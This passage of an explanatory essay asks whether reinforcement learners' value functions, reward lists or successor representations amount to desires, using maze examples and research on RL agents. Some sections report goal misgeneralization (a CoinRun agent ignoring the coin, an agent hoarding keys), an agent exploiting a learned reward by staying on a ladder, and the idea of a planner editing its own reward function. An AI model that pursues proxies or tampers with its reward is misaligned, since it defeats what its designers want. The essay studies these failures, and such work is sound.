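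This failure condition requires a fact about θ* that is independent of the signals, since otherwise sugar could not mislead the agent, and it is not clear what in an animal would fix that fact. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it accurate. We could explain the behaviour of someone who organised their life around holiness even if nothing were holy, because the explanation needs only the person's estimates. The convergence result also needs a true value for the estimates to converge to.

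Evidentialism explains how reflection can change desires without new rewards. In de Font-Reaulx's example, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less before taking a bite. A model-based learner could also do this by predicting how the calories would affect its later rewards, so the example doesn't require a hidden quantity.

All these proposals try to identify reward with a single thing in people. The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), observes that people have several kinds of desires and preferences and, if their brains carry out reinforcement learning, reward functions as well. Anyone who wants AI systems to promote human values therefore has to decide which of these to promote. If a smoker wants to quit but nicotine still triggers the brain's reward signals, the smoker's desire and reward function may conflict.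 Schroeder would have to trace the wish to quit to something else that the smoker's reward system treats as a reward, such as staying healthy. Other philosophers identify desires with learned values instead.

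## The case for and against the value function

Philosophers who identify desires with learned values can point out that, at the moment of choice, the model-free agent in the food-and-water maze relies on its action values alone. If an engineer swapped its values of 8.1 for left and 3.24 for right, it would turn right immediately. If the engineer swapped the rewards for food and water instead, it would still turn left on its next trip, because it would not yet have experienced the change.

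Turning left has instrumental value because it leads to food. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that sensitivity to instrumental value separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with correct answers. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, but Butlin counts only reinforcement learners as agents. A model-free learner is sensitive to instrumental value through its action values, which is a strong reason to think that they are what moves the agent.

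### Desires fitted to reward

Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* extends the case to agents that plan. The planner he describes learns a model of the world but cannot query its reward function about hypothetical plans. It can only observe rewards as they arrive and learn to predict them, so it judges plans by its predictions, using a learned reward model for single steps and a learned value function for the longer run.

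Byrnes compares this arrangement to an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. The agent begins with no desires. If it later gives a scenario 10 points of desire and the scenario brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers the desire to reduce the mismatch. The demon understands neither the world nor what the desires are about, so it follows rules of thumb, such as adjusting the appeal of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The agent and demon together make up a reward-maximising system, while the agent that does the planning pursues its desires.

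An agent's desires can match its rewards only loosely for a long time. One reason, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers", is that learning stops once the agent predicts its rewards accurately. A child learns that eating candy predicts certain reward signals. Years later the same person learns that certain neural signals predict those rewards just as well, but no prediction error remains to make the neural signals attractive. The maze agent would show the same effect, which psychologists call blocking, if it learned a separate value for each thing it saw. Once its estimate for food had reached 10, engineers could hang a lamp over the bowl, and the TD error there would still be 10 − 10 = 0. The lamp would gain no value, although it would have gained some if it had hung there from the beginning.

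In a later post, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes adds that training fits the value function to reward only in situations like those the agent has met, and inventive plans lead to unfamiliar ones. The reward function can correct a bad plan only after the agent has carried it out, which is too late if the plan was to edit the reward function. Byrnes gives the human example of a highly addictive drug, which many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted, even though the brain's reward function would reward taking it. Some opioid addicts also take naltrexone, which Byrnes describes as editing their own reward function to agree with their values.

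In the drug example, an accurate value function could also rank refusing the drug above taking it, if addiction would take away more reward over a lifetime than the drug supplied. The conflict would then be between reward now and reward later, which any value function has to take into account. Byrnes's point requires people who would refuse a drug even if it raised their total reward. Such people probably exist, but avoiding an ordinary addiction doesn't show that someone is one of them.

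Byrnes also deliberately uses the word "desire" instead of "goal" or "utility function". It covers anything that leads an agent to choose one available action over another, from wanting to get out of debt to being unable to resist another cigarette. He regards it as almost tautological that the brain picks the more desirable plan. These desires needn't be consistent, because the demon edits them piecemeal, and the same plan may be attractive when the agent thinks of it one way and unattractive when it thinks of it another way. Learned values fit this notion well, but a desire in this broad sense may be for something that is only a means to an end, such as catching the bus.

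### A mixture of goals and knowledge

Planning makes it easier to separate ends from means. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. The paper also argues that learners that use a model for forward search, tracing where actions would lead before choosing one, can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. A planner in the maze predicts that food lies to the left and gives food a favourable score, which together resemble a reason for turning left, whereas the model-free agent has only the number 8.1.

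A value estimate combines how good the outcome is with how likely and how distant it is. Suppose an agent's estimate for the left arm is 6.3. The agent may have learned that food is worth 10 and turns up seven times in ten, since 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. It may have found food every time but received a reward of only 7 for it, since 0.9 × 7 = 6.3. Or it may have found food worth 10 every time but have a discount factor of 0.63. The first agent differs from the maze agent in what it has learned about the route, the second in its reward and the third in its discount factor, but an investigator couldn't tell them apart from this estimate. Looking up the estimate for food would help here because the episode ends with the food, but in most tasks the next state's value also mixes reward, probability and delay.

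Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning also mix reward with knowledge of the world. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe or collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. It was trained with PPO, an actor-critic method. The researchers froze the critic, altered one thing at a time in a scene, and recorded how the predicted value changed.

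The agent can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.61% of cases, the critic predicted a higher value for a scene with both diamond and pickaxe than for any version lacking one or both. If it had merely associated diamonds with reward, adding one to the scene should have raised the predicted value whether or not the agent had the tool. Nearby water or food also usually raised the value more when the agent was short of it and in poor health than when it was well supplied. Naderi and colleagues conclude that a supposedly model-free agent had learned an implicit model of its world.

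They also found that predicted value tends to fall as the agent succeeds. In 89.1% of the pairs they tested, giving the agent the tools and materials typical of a late stage of the game lowered the prediction in both early and late scenes. This happens because each achievement is rewarded only once, so an agent with a full inventory has little reward left to earn. Someone who took the critic's output as a measure of what the agent wanted would therefore conclude that it wanted an empty inventory.

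The value of a state, V, leaves out reward that the agent has already collected. To compare actions, an agent has to add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, r + γV. An agent that chose the next state by V alone might refuse to pick up iron that gives a reward, because that reward would no longer be available afterwards. Action values avoid this problem by including the reward for the step, but they still mix goals with knowledge of the world.

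*Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that identifying people's values with either the expected value of actions or the intrinsic reward of outcomes is incomplete, because people and other animals can also express what matters to them in how they divide up the space of possibilities. In the maze, an agent whose states did not distinguish clean water from dirty water could not assign them different values, however accurately it learned.

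### Direction of fit

Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is something for the world to match. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list has butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record.

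By this test, a value estimate is like the detective's record, because further trips through the maze correct it. Sripada relies on the same feature when comparing values to a Bayesian's degrees of belief.

But the estimate also moves the agent to act, which an ordinary belief doesn't do on its own. An animal that believes food lies to the left won't go there for it unless it is hungry, whereas a higher action value for turning left is enough to send the agent left. A defender of the belief view could reply that the rule "take the action with the highest value" moves the agent, not the estimate itself. The agent would then have one desire, for return, and many beliefs about how to obtain it. But this attributes to the agent a desire for something it may never represent, which was Turner's objection to treating reward as the goal.

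Correction by experience is also weaker evidence than it appears, because people revise their desires after new experiences too. Byrnes mentions someone who expects not to enjoy a film a second time and finds that they like it even more. Their desire to see it a third time may well grow. If only their belief about the film has changed, and what they want is enjoyment, then almost everything people say they want turns into a belief about enjoyment, a conclusion that critics of hedonism have long resisted.

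A better reply is that learned values can persist after the reward that produced them is gone. A miser who once wanted money for what it could buy may go on hoarding when there is nothing left to buy. A value that still directs the agent at that point looks less like a forecast of reward and more like an aim.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found something like this in artificial agents. They trained 108 agents to find objects in small mazes, most of them in two stages. An agent might learn to find a black diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second. The researchers then put two objects in each maze, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which one the agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would usually prefer in about 90% of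 held-out pairs.

The agents continued to favour shapes and colours from the first stage even when these were irrelevant in the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more strongly and the new feature less than they otherwise would have. We would expect this if Finders Keepers operated across stages of training, because the old feature already predicts much of the reward.

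These results don't establish that what persisted was a desire rather than a belief. In the experiments where Brown and Young observed the persistence, each training maze contained only the current goal object, so the agent rarely got direct evidence in the second stage that the old goal no longer earned reward. Without such evidence, a belief could also persist. Brown and Young also inferred the preferences from behaviour rather than reading them from a value function.

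In an earlier experiment, an agent kept pursuing a means beyond the point where it was useful. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained in mazes with keys and chests. The agent received reward only for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth having. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

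*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) analyses the same kind of game by comparing the true goal with a substitute that rewards keys for their own sake. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, both goals lead to much the same behaviour, because an agent that likes keys still ends up opening chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, behaviour differs more because the substitute goal favours long detours. Training on the first kind of level therefore does little to correct an attachment to keys. If an agent kept learning on the second kind, its detours would delay its reward, and the attachment would probably weaken. How far a learned value resembles a desire may thus depend on whether the agent is still learning and on what situations it encounters.

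### When the actor and the critic disagree

In actor-critic methods, the actor picks the actions, and the critic's value function only helps to train the actor. If training made the actor's choices match the critic's values, one could still infer the agent's goal from the critic.

Langosco and colleagues tested this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin worth a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end, which had become a substitute for the coin.

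They then examined the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had also learned a substitute. To test whether it was the same substitute the agent pursued, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so an agent pursuing high value should have stopped there or come back. The agent instead passed through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it.

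The designers had wanted the agent to get the coin, but the actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. The critic's values would therefore have been a poor guide to where the agent was heading. The value it gave the wall also had little to do with the coin's actual position, because a critic trained only on levels with the coin at the wall can predict reward well from the wall alone. Placing the coin elsewhere in even 2% of training levels made a large difference to the agent's behaviour.

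Later work suggests why such splits arise. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) compared agents whose actor and critic shared a learned representation of the screen with agents whose actor and critic each had their own. The separate representations contained different information. In PPO agents playing a suite of games that includes CoinRun, the critic's representation contained 35% more information than a shared one about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's contained 20% less. The critic's also contained far more information about which situations follow one another.

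Their example of an assembly line shows why. An inspector has to accept good parts and reject defective ones. An actor can do this using only information about whether the current part is good or defective. A critic has to predict all the reward still to come, which also depends on things like how many parts are left. Garcin and colleagues did not test directly for differing goals, since they did not move coins or walls to see what each component had learned to favour. But if the two components depend on different features of a scene, it is not surprising that they generalise differently when those features no longer occur together.

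The actor and critic sometimes agree. The Crafter agent studied by Naderi and colleagues ended 69% of its episodes by entering lava, which stops the game without a penalty, whereas starving slowly loses it reward each time its health drops. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic predicted more future loss than gain in about 72% of cases. The actor's behaviour was broadly consistent with that prediction. After the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped ending its episodes this way and became much better at the hardest tasks.

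### What happens when value is treated as reward

Another way to test the claim that values are goals is to give them to an agent as its goals. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an agent whose reward function mistakenly includes some of a person's value function. They show that even slight "conflation" of reward and value, as they call this mistake, can produce the worst possible result.

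Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- The common state has a reward of 0. Choosing "move" succeeds with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. From here the agent can move on to the terminal goal or stay as long as it likes.
- The terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

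The agent runs forever, and the person wants it to earn the highest average reward per step. The best policy is to move at every step. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the agent then spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. In general, the average is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which earns an average of −1.

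With no discounting, the total reward would grow without limit, so Marklund and colleagues use relative values. A state's relative value is the expected sum of future rewards after subtracting the best average reward, 1.12, from each. Only differences between these values matter, so the common state's value can be set to 0. The instrumental goal then has a value of 16.76 and the terminal goal 18.88. These values are close, despite rewards of −1 and 20 respectively, because the instrumental goal leads directly to the terminal goal.

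A mistaken reward function r̂, the proxy, conflates reward r with optimal value V* to degree β if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. As with utilities, the scale and the added constant make no difference to behaviour, so c and k can be ignored. At β = 0.10, the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value.

| State | True reward | Relative value | Proxy at β = 0.10 | Proxy at β = 0.15 |
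|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.76 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.88 | 19.89 | 19.83 |

At β = 0.10, always moving earns an average proxy reward of 1.22, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.78, so the agent still behaves well. At β = 0.15, always moving earns 1.26 and staying earns 1.66, so the agent stays and its average true reward falls from 1.12 to −1. The switch happens at a β of about 0.126. For large M and small ε, the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so with M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, a β of just over 0.002 is enough to make the agent stay. By the theorem, however small the minimum degree of conflation is, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has an average true reward of −1.

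This is worse than doing nothing, since an agent that never left the common state would average 0. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a later paper by the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), distinguishes harmful results from merely suboptimal ones. It counts an agent as catastrophic only if the result is worse than if nobody had deployed it, and measures severity by how far the result falls towards the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

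The agent fails because it is rewarded repeatedly for the same prospect. The instrumental goal has a high value because a reward of 20 is one step away. If the agent receives part of that value as reward on every step, it can keep collecting it without ever taking the step to the 20. If the reward is instead the advantage of an action, which is the action's value minus the state's value, staying at the instrumental goal earns −2.12 and moving earns 0, so the agent moves on. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and colleagues showing that using optimal advantages as rewards preserves the best policies, although agents did poorly in several tasks when the learned advantages were only approximate.

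The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but poorly rewarded state is easy to revisit. They point to a 2018 study in which agents played Atari games using reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key and then complete the level. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped any further reward. The researchers acknowledge that a reward function learned this way is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value, so the game illustrates the pattern but does not confirm the theorem.

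These results leave open whether a learner's values act as desires in its own decisions. They count against using someone's value function as a statement of their goals. A procedure like Ku's would risk this mistake if it treated the values stored in a person's brain as their preferences. A system that made the mistake might help people reach an instrumental goal and then keep them there.

### Separating reward from belief

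The learned reward function in *Montezuma's Revenge* included value, or expected future reward, because of how people judge behaviour. In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent and choose the one they prefer. The learning algorithm assumes that a clip's appeal depends on the sum of its rewards. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, so a clip that ends on the top rung of a ladder looks promising even if the agent has not yet earned anything.

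Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the algorithm learns the value function up to a constant if people choose in this way, the clips show single moves from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, the resulting agent gets the worst average for any M above about 1.08. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a blend of reward and value.

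The proposed remedy is to model both parts. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, assume that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value they assign to its final state:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

In one example, an agent moves through a grid that contains a treasure, and each step has a reward of −1. Clip A has a total reward of −1 and ends at the left edge. Clip B has a total reward of −2 and ends elsewhere. A person who thinks the grid wraps around, so that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right near the treasure, might expect a further −1 after clip A and −3 after clip B. This person prefers A, by −2 to −5. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end might expect a further −9 after A and still −3 after B, and would prefer B, by −5 to −10. The two people want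 the same thing but disagree about how the grid works. A method that counts only the rewards within the clips has to attribute the second person's choice to a difference in what they want.

The learning algorithm searches for a reward function and a value function that together explain the choices. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if such a pair reproduces all of a person's preferences between clips, its reward function also correctly ranks complete futures for that person. The value function captures the person's beliefs, which can be false.

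The method was tested with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side, and so gave high values to all the corners. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the two final values then cancel and only the rewards along the way affect the choice. Pairing clips this way would also help with the agent whose estimate for the left arm was 6.3. If eating and drinking both led to the same exit, comparing clips that ended there would reveal the rewards for food and water, unaffected by the chance of finding either.

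The proof assumes that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete futures, which Bowling and colleagues showed to be a substantive requirement. It also assumes that the person judges every clip using the same beliefs about how the future will unfold. These beliefs may be mistaken, but they can't change between comparisons, and they must imply that the starting point has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. Real people may well violate this second assumption, for instance by becoming more hopeful about the left edge after watching several clips that end there. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumed, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with human judges.

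Marklund and Van Roy separate reward from belief by analysing choices from the outside. An agent with a successor representation makes a related separation in its own memory.

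## The successor representation: separating expected occupancy from reward

The successor representation (SR) is a table, M, of expected visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Dayan introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993) to help learners generalise, on the principle that two states are similar if similar states follow them. An agent with an SR also keeps a list, R, of the reward in each state, and multiplies M by R to get the value of each state. M appears to represent the agent's beliefs and R its desires, so R is an obvious candidate for its utility function.

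### From values to expected visits

Let P be the table of transition probabilities under a fixed policy. If the policy in the food-and-water maze is "go left", P has a 1 from the start to the left arm and a 1 from the left arm to the food. The episode ends at the food, so the row for food contains only zeros. A state's value is the reward there now, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, two steps later and so on:

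V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + …

*Reward Bases*, which models how a brain might learn about several types of reward, derives the SR by taking R outside the brackets:

V = (I + γP + γ²P² + …)R = MR

Here I is the identity matrix, which has a 1 where a state's row meets its own column and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the series in brackets by (I − γP) cancels every term except I, so

M = (I − γP)⁻¹

The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with each visit multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "go left", the table for the maze is:

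| Starting from | Start | Left arm | Food | Right arm | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Left arm | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Food | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right arm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent is at the start now, will be in the left arm after one step and will reach the food after two. Of these states, only the food has a reward, so the start is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, as before. If the agent chose an arm by tossing a coin, the start's row would contain 0.45 for each arm and 0.405 for each bowl, and the start would be worth 4.05 + 1.62 = 5.67. The entries are not probabilities, because they can exceed 1. If the agent could stay at the food for ever, the food's own entry would be 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

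The agent can learn M without knowing P, using Dayan's TD rule. After moving from s to s′, it updates the entry in row s for every state j:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

The term 1(s = j) is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. The update is the ordinary TD rule with a visit to j in place of a reward, so each column of M is the value function of an imaginary agent whose only reward is 1 for being in that column's state. After three trips to the left from a table of zeros, at a learning rate of 0.5, the start's entry for food is about 0.101. Multiplied by 10, this gives 1.01, the same estimate that the ordinary TD learner had reached after three trips. So the SR doesn't help the agent learn this maze faster, but it does help when the rewards change afterwards.

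### A change the agent can handle

To choose between actions, the agent needs a row for each first action. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, describe a version of the SR that has one. At the start of the maze the two rows are:

| First action | Start | Left arm | Food | Right arm | Water | Value if food is 10 | Value if food is 0 |
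|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Suppose an experimenter empties the food bowl and places the agent beside it until the agent has learned that the reward there is now 0. This changes one number in R. Back at the start, the agent multiplies its rows by the new R, gets 0 for left and 3.24 for right, and immediately turns right.

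An agent with stored action values still has 8.1 for left and 3.24 for right, because nothing has happened at the start state to change them. At a learning rate of 0.5, it makes four more trips to the empty bowl before it turns right. A model-based planner would switch immediately, but it would have to trace each route to its end. The SR agent only multiplies and adds, but it has to store an entry for every pair of states, or 25 entries for the maze and a million for a world of 1,000 states.

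Russek and colleagues simulated the same ability in a larger maze. Their agent first wandered at random without reward. They then repeatedly placed it on a square that now held a reward, without letting it walk there. On its first test, its values led it along the shortest path from a distant starting point. A simpler TD learner that could look one step ahead had learned nothing about how to get there.

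### A change the agent cannot handle

Now suppose the food is still worth 10, but someone swaps the arms' exits, so that the left arm leads to water and the right arm to food. The agent learns this only by being placed in each arm and seeing where it comes out. It corrects its rows for the two arms but not its rows for the start, because it has made no move from there. Those rows still give 8.1 for left and 3.24 for right, so the agent goes left and reaches the water.

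The agent's table is now inconsistent, because in one row the left arm leads to water and in another going left from the start leads to food. A planner that stored single steps would combine "left leads to the left arm" with "the left arm leads to water" and turn right. An SR agent could also avoid the mistake here by looking one step ahead to the rows for the arms, but only because the arms are next to the start. In the larger maze of Russek and colleagues, an agent that had learned about a new barrier by standing beside it still walked towards the barrier from further away.

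Practice may not correct the error either. At a learning rate of 0.5, each trip to the left halves the difference between the computed value of going left and its true value of 3.24, so the computed value falls from 8.1 to 5.67, 4.46, 3.85 and so on. It always stays above 3.24, the value that the outdated row gives for going right, so an agent that always chose the higher value would keep going left and drinking water forever.

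Russek and colleagues considered two remedies. The agent can store single-step transitions and recompute M from them before each choice, or it can replay remembered moves between choices and update M from those. Both worked in the barrier task, although they bring back some of the computation the SR was supposed to save.

### Whether the reward list is a utility function

The reward function R fits what we ordinarily expect of a goal better than the value function V does. Changing R at the moment of choice can change the choice. When the agent observes where its actions lead, it corrects the successor representation M but leaves R unchanged. The empty left arm has a reward of 0 under R but a value of 9 under V. After someone swaps the exits, food still has a higher reward than water, so the agent's wrong turn is clearly a mistake about the route.

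Researchers often describe the rewards as preferences. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) suggests that a list of reward weights can represent an agent's "taste", as when a thirsty animal cares more about water. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) calls such weights "feature preferences".

Some of the agent's preferences may still be outside R, because M includes the discount factor, and the theorem of Bowling and colleagues derives discounting from the agent's preferences. If γ fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the start's entry for food in M would fall from 0.81 to 0.25, even though the maze had not changed.

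R may also contain beliefs. Barreto and colleagues point out that a weight can indicate how available something is as well as how desirable it is. If an agent doesn't distinguish full bowls from empty ones, its single weight for bowls reflects both how desirable the contents are and how likely a bowl is to be full.

The weights also depend on how the agent learns them. Russek and colleagues let their agent learn its weights from TD errors in value, because this yields good values even while M is still inaccurate, but the weights then compensate for the errors in M. Suppose the left arm's row gives food an entry of 0.45 when it should be 0.9. To get the correct values of 10 for the food and 9 for the left arm, the agent needs a weight of 10 on the food and 4.5 on the left arm, since 4.5 + 0.45 × 10 = 9. The left arm gets a weight of 4.5 only because M is wrong, not because it is rewarding.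 An agent that learned each weight from the immediate reward alone would avoid this problem.

### Old goals in the map

M is a deeper problem because it depends on the policy, which earlier rewards shaped. Under the policy "go left", the start state's row contains 0.81 for food and 0 for water because food was once the better reward. After the reward for food drops to 0, this row gives the start a value of 0, even though the start is worth 3.24 if the agent goes right.

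With a separate row for each first action, the agent recovers from this at the start, but not at earlier choices. Suppose it is in a room where it can either enter the maze or eat a crumb one step away for a reward of 2. The crumb's discounted value is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Entering the maze is worth 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 if the agent will then turn right, but a map based on turning left gives 0, so the agent chooses the crumb. It knows the new rewards and the maze's layout hasn't changed, so its mistake comes from a prediction of its own behavior that no longer fits what it wants.

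Russek and colleagues found the same weakness in simulation. Their agent learned to reach one reward from two starting points, then discovered a larger reward elsewhere. From one starting point it kept heading for the smaller reward, even when it recomputed M from accurate transitions, because it still predicted from its past choices that it would turn away from the larger one. Given 10,000 replayed moves, the agent overcame this by imagining that it took the best action under its new rewards at each remembered step.

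*Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* considers whether an SR that fails to adjust could help explain addictive behaviour. There is also some neural evidence that reward can affect this kind of map. In *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman propose that place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, encode the columns of M. The column for a location shows how strongly each starting point predicts a visit there. Their model predicts that cells near a reward will fire over a larger area once the animal tends to go there, as experimenters have observed.

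An agent could reduce the problem by keeping several maps. Barreto and colleagues store one for each of several policies, evaluate all the policies with the new rewards, and take the action with the highest value under any of them. They prove that, if the stored values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best of the old ones. In the room with the crumb, an agent with maps for both "go left" and "go right" would find that the maze is worth entering. Barreto and colleagues also tested the method on 250 successive tasks in which an agent collected objects whose rewards kept changing. The method's average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies. The maps still reflect old goals, though, because the agent only has maps for policies it once had reason to learn.

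*Proto Successor Measure* (2024) goes further by expressing the occupancies of any policy as a weighted combination of components that all policies share. In the maze, the start's row under any policy is a mixture of the "left" row and the "right" row. These two rows depend only on the maze, while the policy determines the proportions of the mixture. The agent still has to find the right proportions whenever its goals change.

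### The default representation

Piray and Daw (2021) argue in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* that goal information "inseparably infects the map" in an SR. Building the map for a fixed policy, such as tossing a coin at every junction, is not enough by itself to prevent this. With that map, the start would be worth 1.62 after the food disappears and entering the maze would be worth 0.9 × 1.62 = 1.46, so the agent would still choose the crumb.

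Piray and Daw use a fixed default policy but allow the agent to depart from it at a cost. At each state the agent's net gain is

r(s) − λKL(π‖π_d)

where π is the policy it adopts and π_d the default. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is 0 when they are identical. The number λ sets how much departures cost. There is no discounting, and the goals are terminal states, at which the episode ends.

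This cost turns a difficult optimisation into a simple calculation. Ordinarily the best action now depends on the best action at the next junction, and so on to the end. With the added cost, the best values satisfy

exp(V/λ) = D P_G exp(R_G/λ)

R_G lists the rewards at the goals, and P_G gives the chance of stepping to each goal from each other state under the default policy. D is the default representation:

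D = [diag(exp(−R_N/λ)) − P_N]⁻¹

R_N lists the rewards at the non-terminal states, P_N gives the probabilities of moving between those states under the default policy, and "diag" turns a list into a diagonal matrix. If every non-terminal reward is 0, D is the undiscounted SR for the default policy.

Suppose λ = 1 and the default policy in the maze is to toss a coin, so that it reaches food and water with a probability of 0.5 each. When the reward for food drops to 0, exp(V) = 0.5 × e⁰ + 0.5 × e⁴ = 27.8, so V = 3.33. The agent turns right about 98% of the time. In the room with the crumb, it compares 3.33 for the maze with 2 for the crumb and enters the maze about four times in five. D doesn't change when the food disappears, because it is computed from the default policy and not from a policy of going left. The method works because exponentials exaggerate the difference between rewards, so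 the larger one dominates the average.

In simulations, Piray and Daw's agent made near-optimal choices in trees with seven levels of decisions, and it needed only one D to find the shortest path between any two squares of a ten-by-ten maze. They also cite recordings of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations. The firing patterns changed when walls forced rats to run back and forth along a hairpin route, but not when rats had learned to run the same route in an open space. This suggests that at least part of the brain's map stays the same when behaviour changes, whereas an SR for the animal's current policy would change.

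With this stability, the agent's value is 3.33, below the 4 it could get by always turning right, because it sometimes turns another way and is penalized for leaving the default. A smaller λ reduces the loss. At λ = 0.1 the value is 3.93, while at λ = 10 the agent turns right only 60% of the time. Piray and Daw observe that a very small λ would require a brain to multiply tiny occupancies by enormous exponentials, which takes great precision.

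Old goals can also influence behaviour through the default policy. If the default had drifted towards the agent's usual behaviour and now went left 99% of the time, the agent at λ = 1 would turn right on only 36% of trips after the food disappeared. If the default were always to go left, the agent could never turn right. Piray and Daw regard this bias as an explanation of habits. In one simulation, they trained the default policy for 1,000 episodes on a goal in one of four rooms. When they moved the goal to another room, the agent tended to enter the old room first.

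D's most important drawback for identifying what the agent wants is that it contains R_N, so it no longer separates wants from beliefs. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, show that each entry of D adds up the routes between two states, weighting each route by its probability and by the exponential of the rewards along it. Only the rewards at terminal states can change without changing D. If the left arm acquires a puddle with a reward of −2, the start's entry for that arm drops from 0.5 to 0.07. The entry would also be 0.07 if the arm were dry and the default policy seldom went there. Tse and colleagues make use of this property, for instance to guide agents away from unpleasant regions, and *DROGO* (2026) develops related methods.

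The exact solution also assumes that the agent can fully control where it goes next. Piray and Daw give an approximate extension to uncertain worlds, and an example where the extension fails. In the example, one option leads to a gamble that gives 10 or −10 with equal chances, whatever the agent does. The method overrates the gamble because it treats the outcome as if the agent could control it.

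### One set of rewards, many sets of weights

A table with an entry for every pair of states is impractical in a large world. Barreto and colleagues therefore describe each state or transition by a short list of features, φ, and express the reward as a weighted sum:

r = φ · w

The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. The successor features, ψ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature after an action, so the action value is

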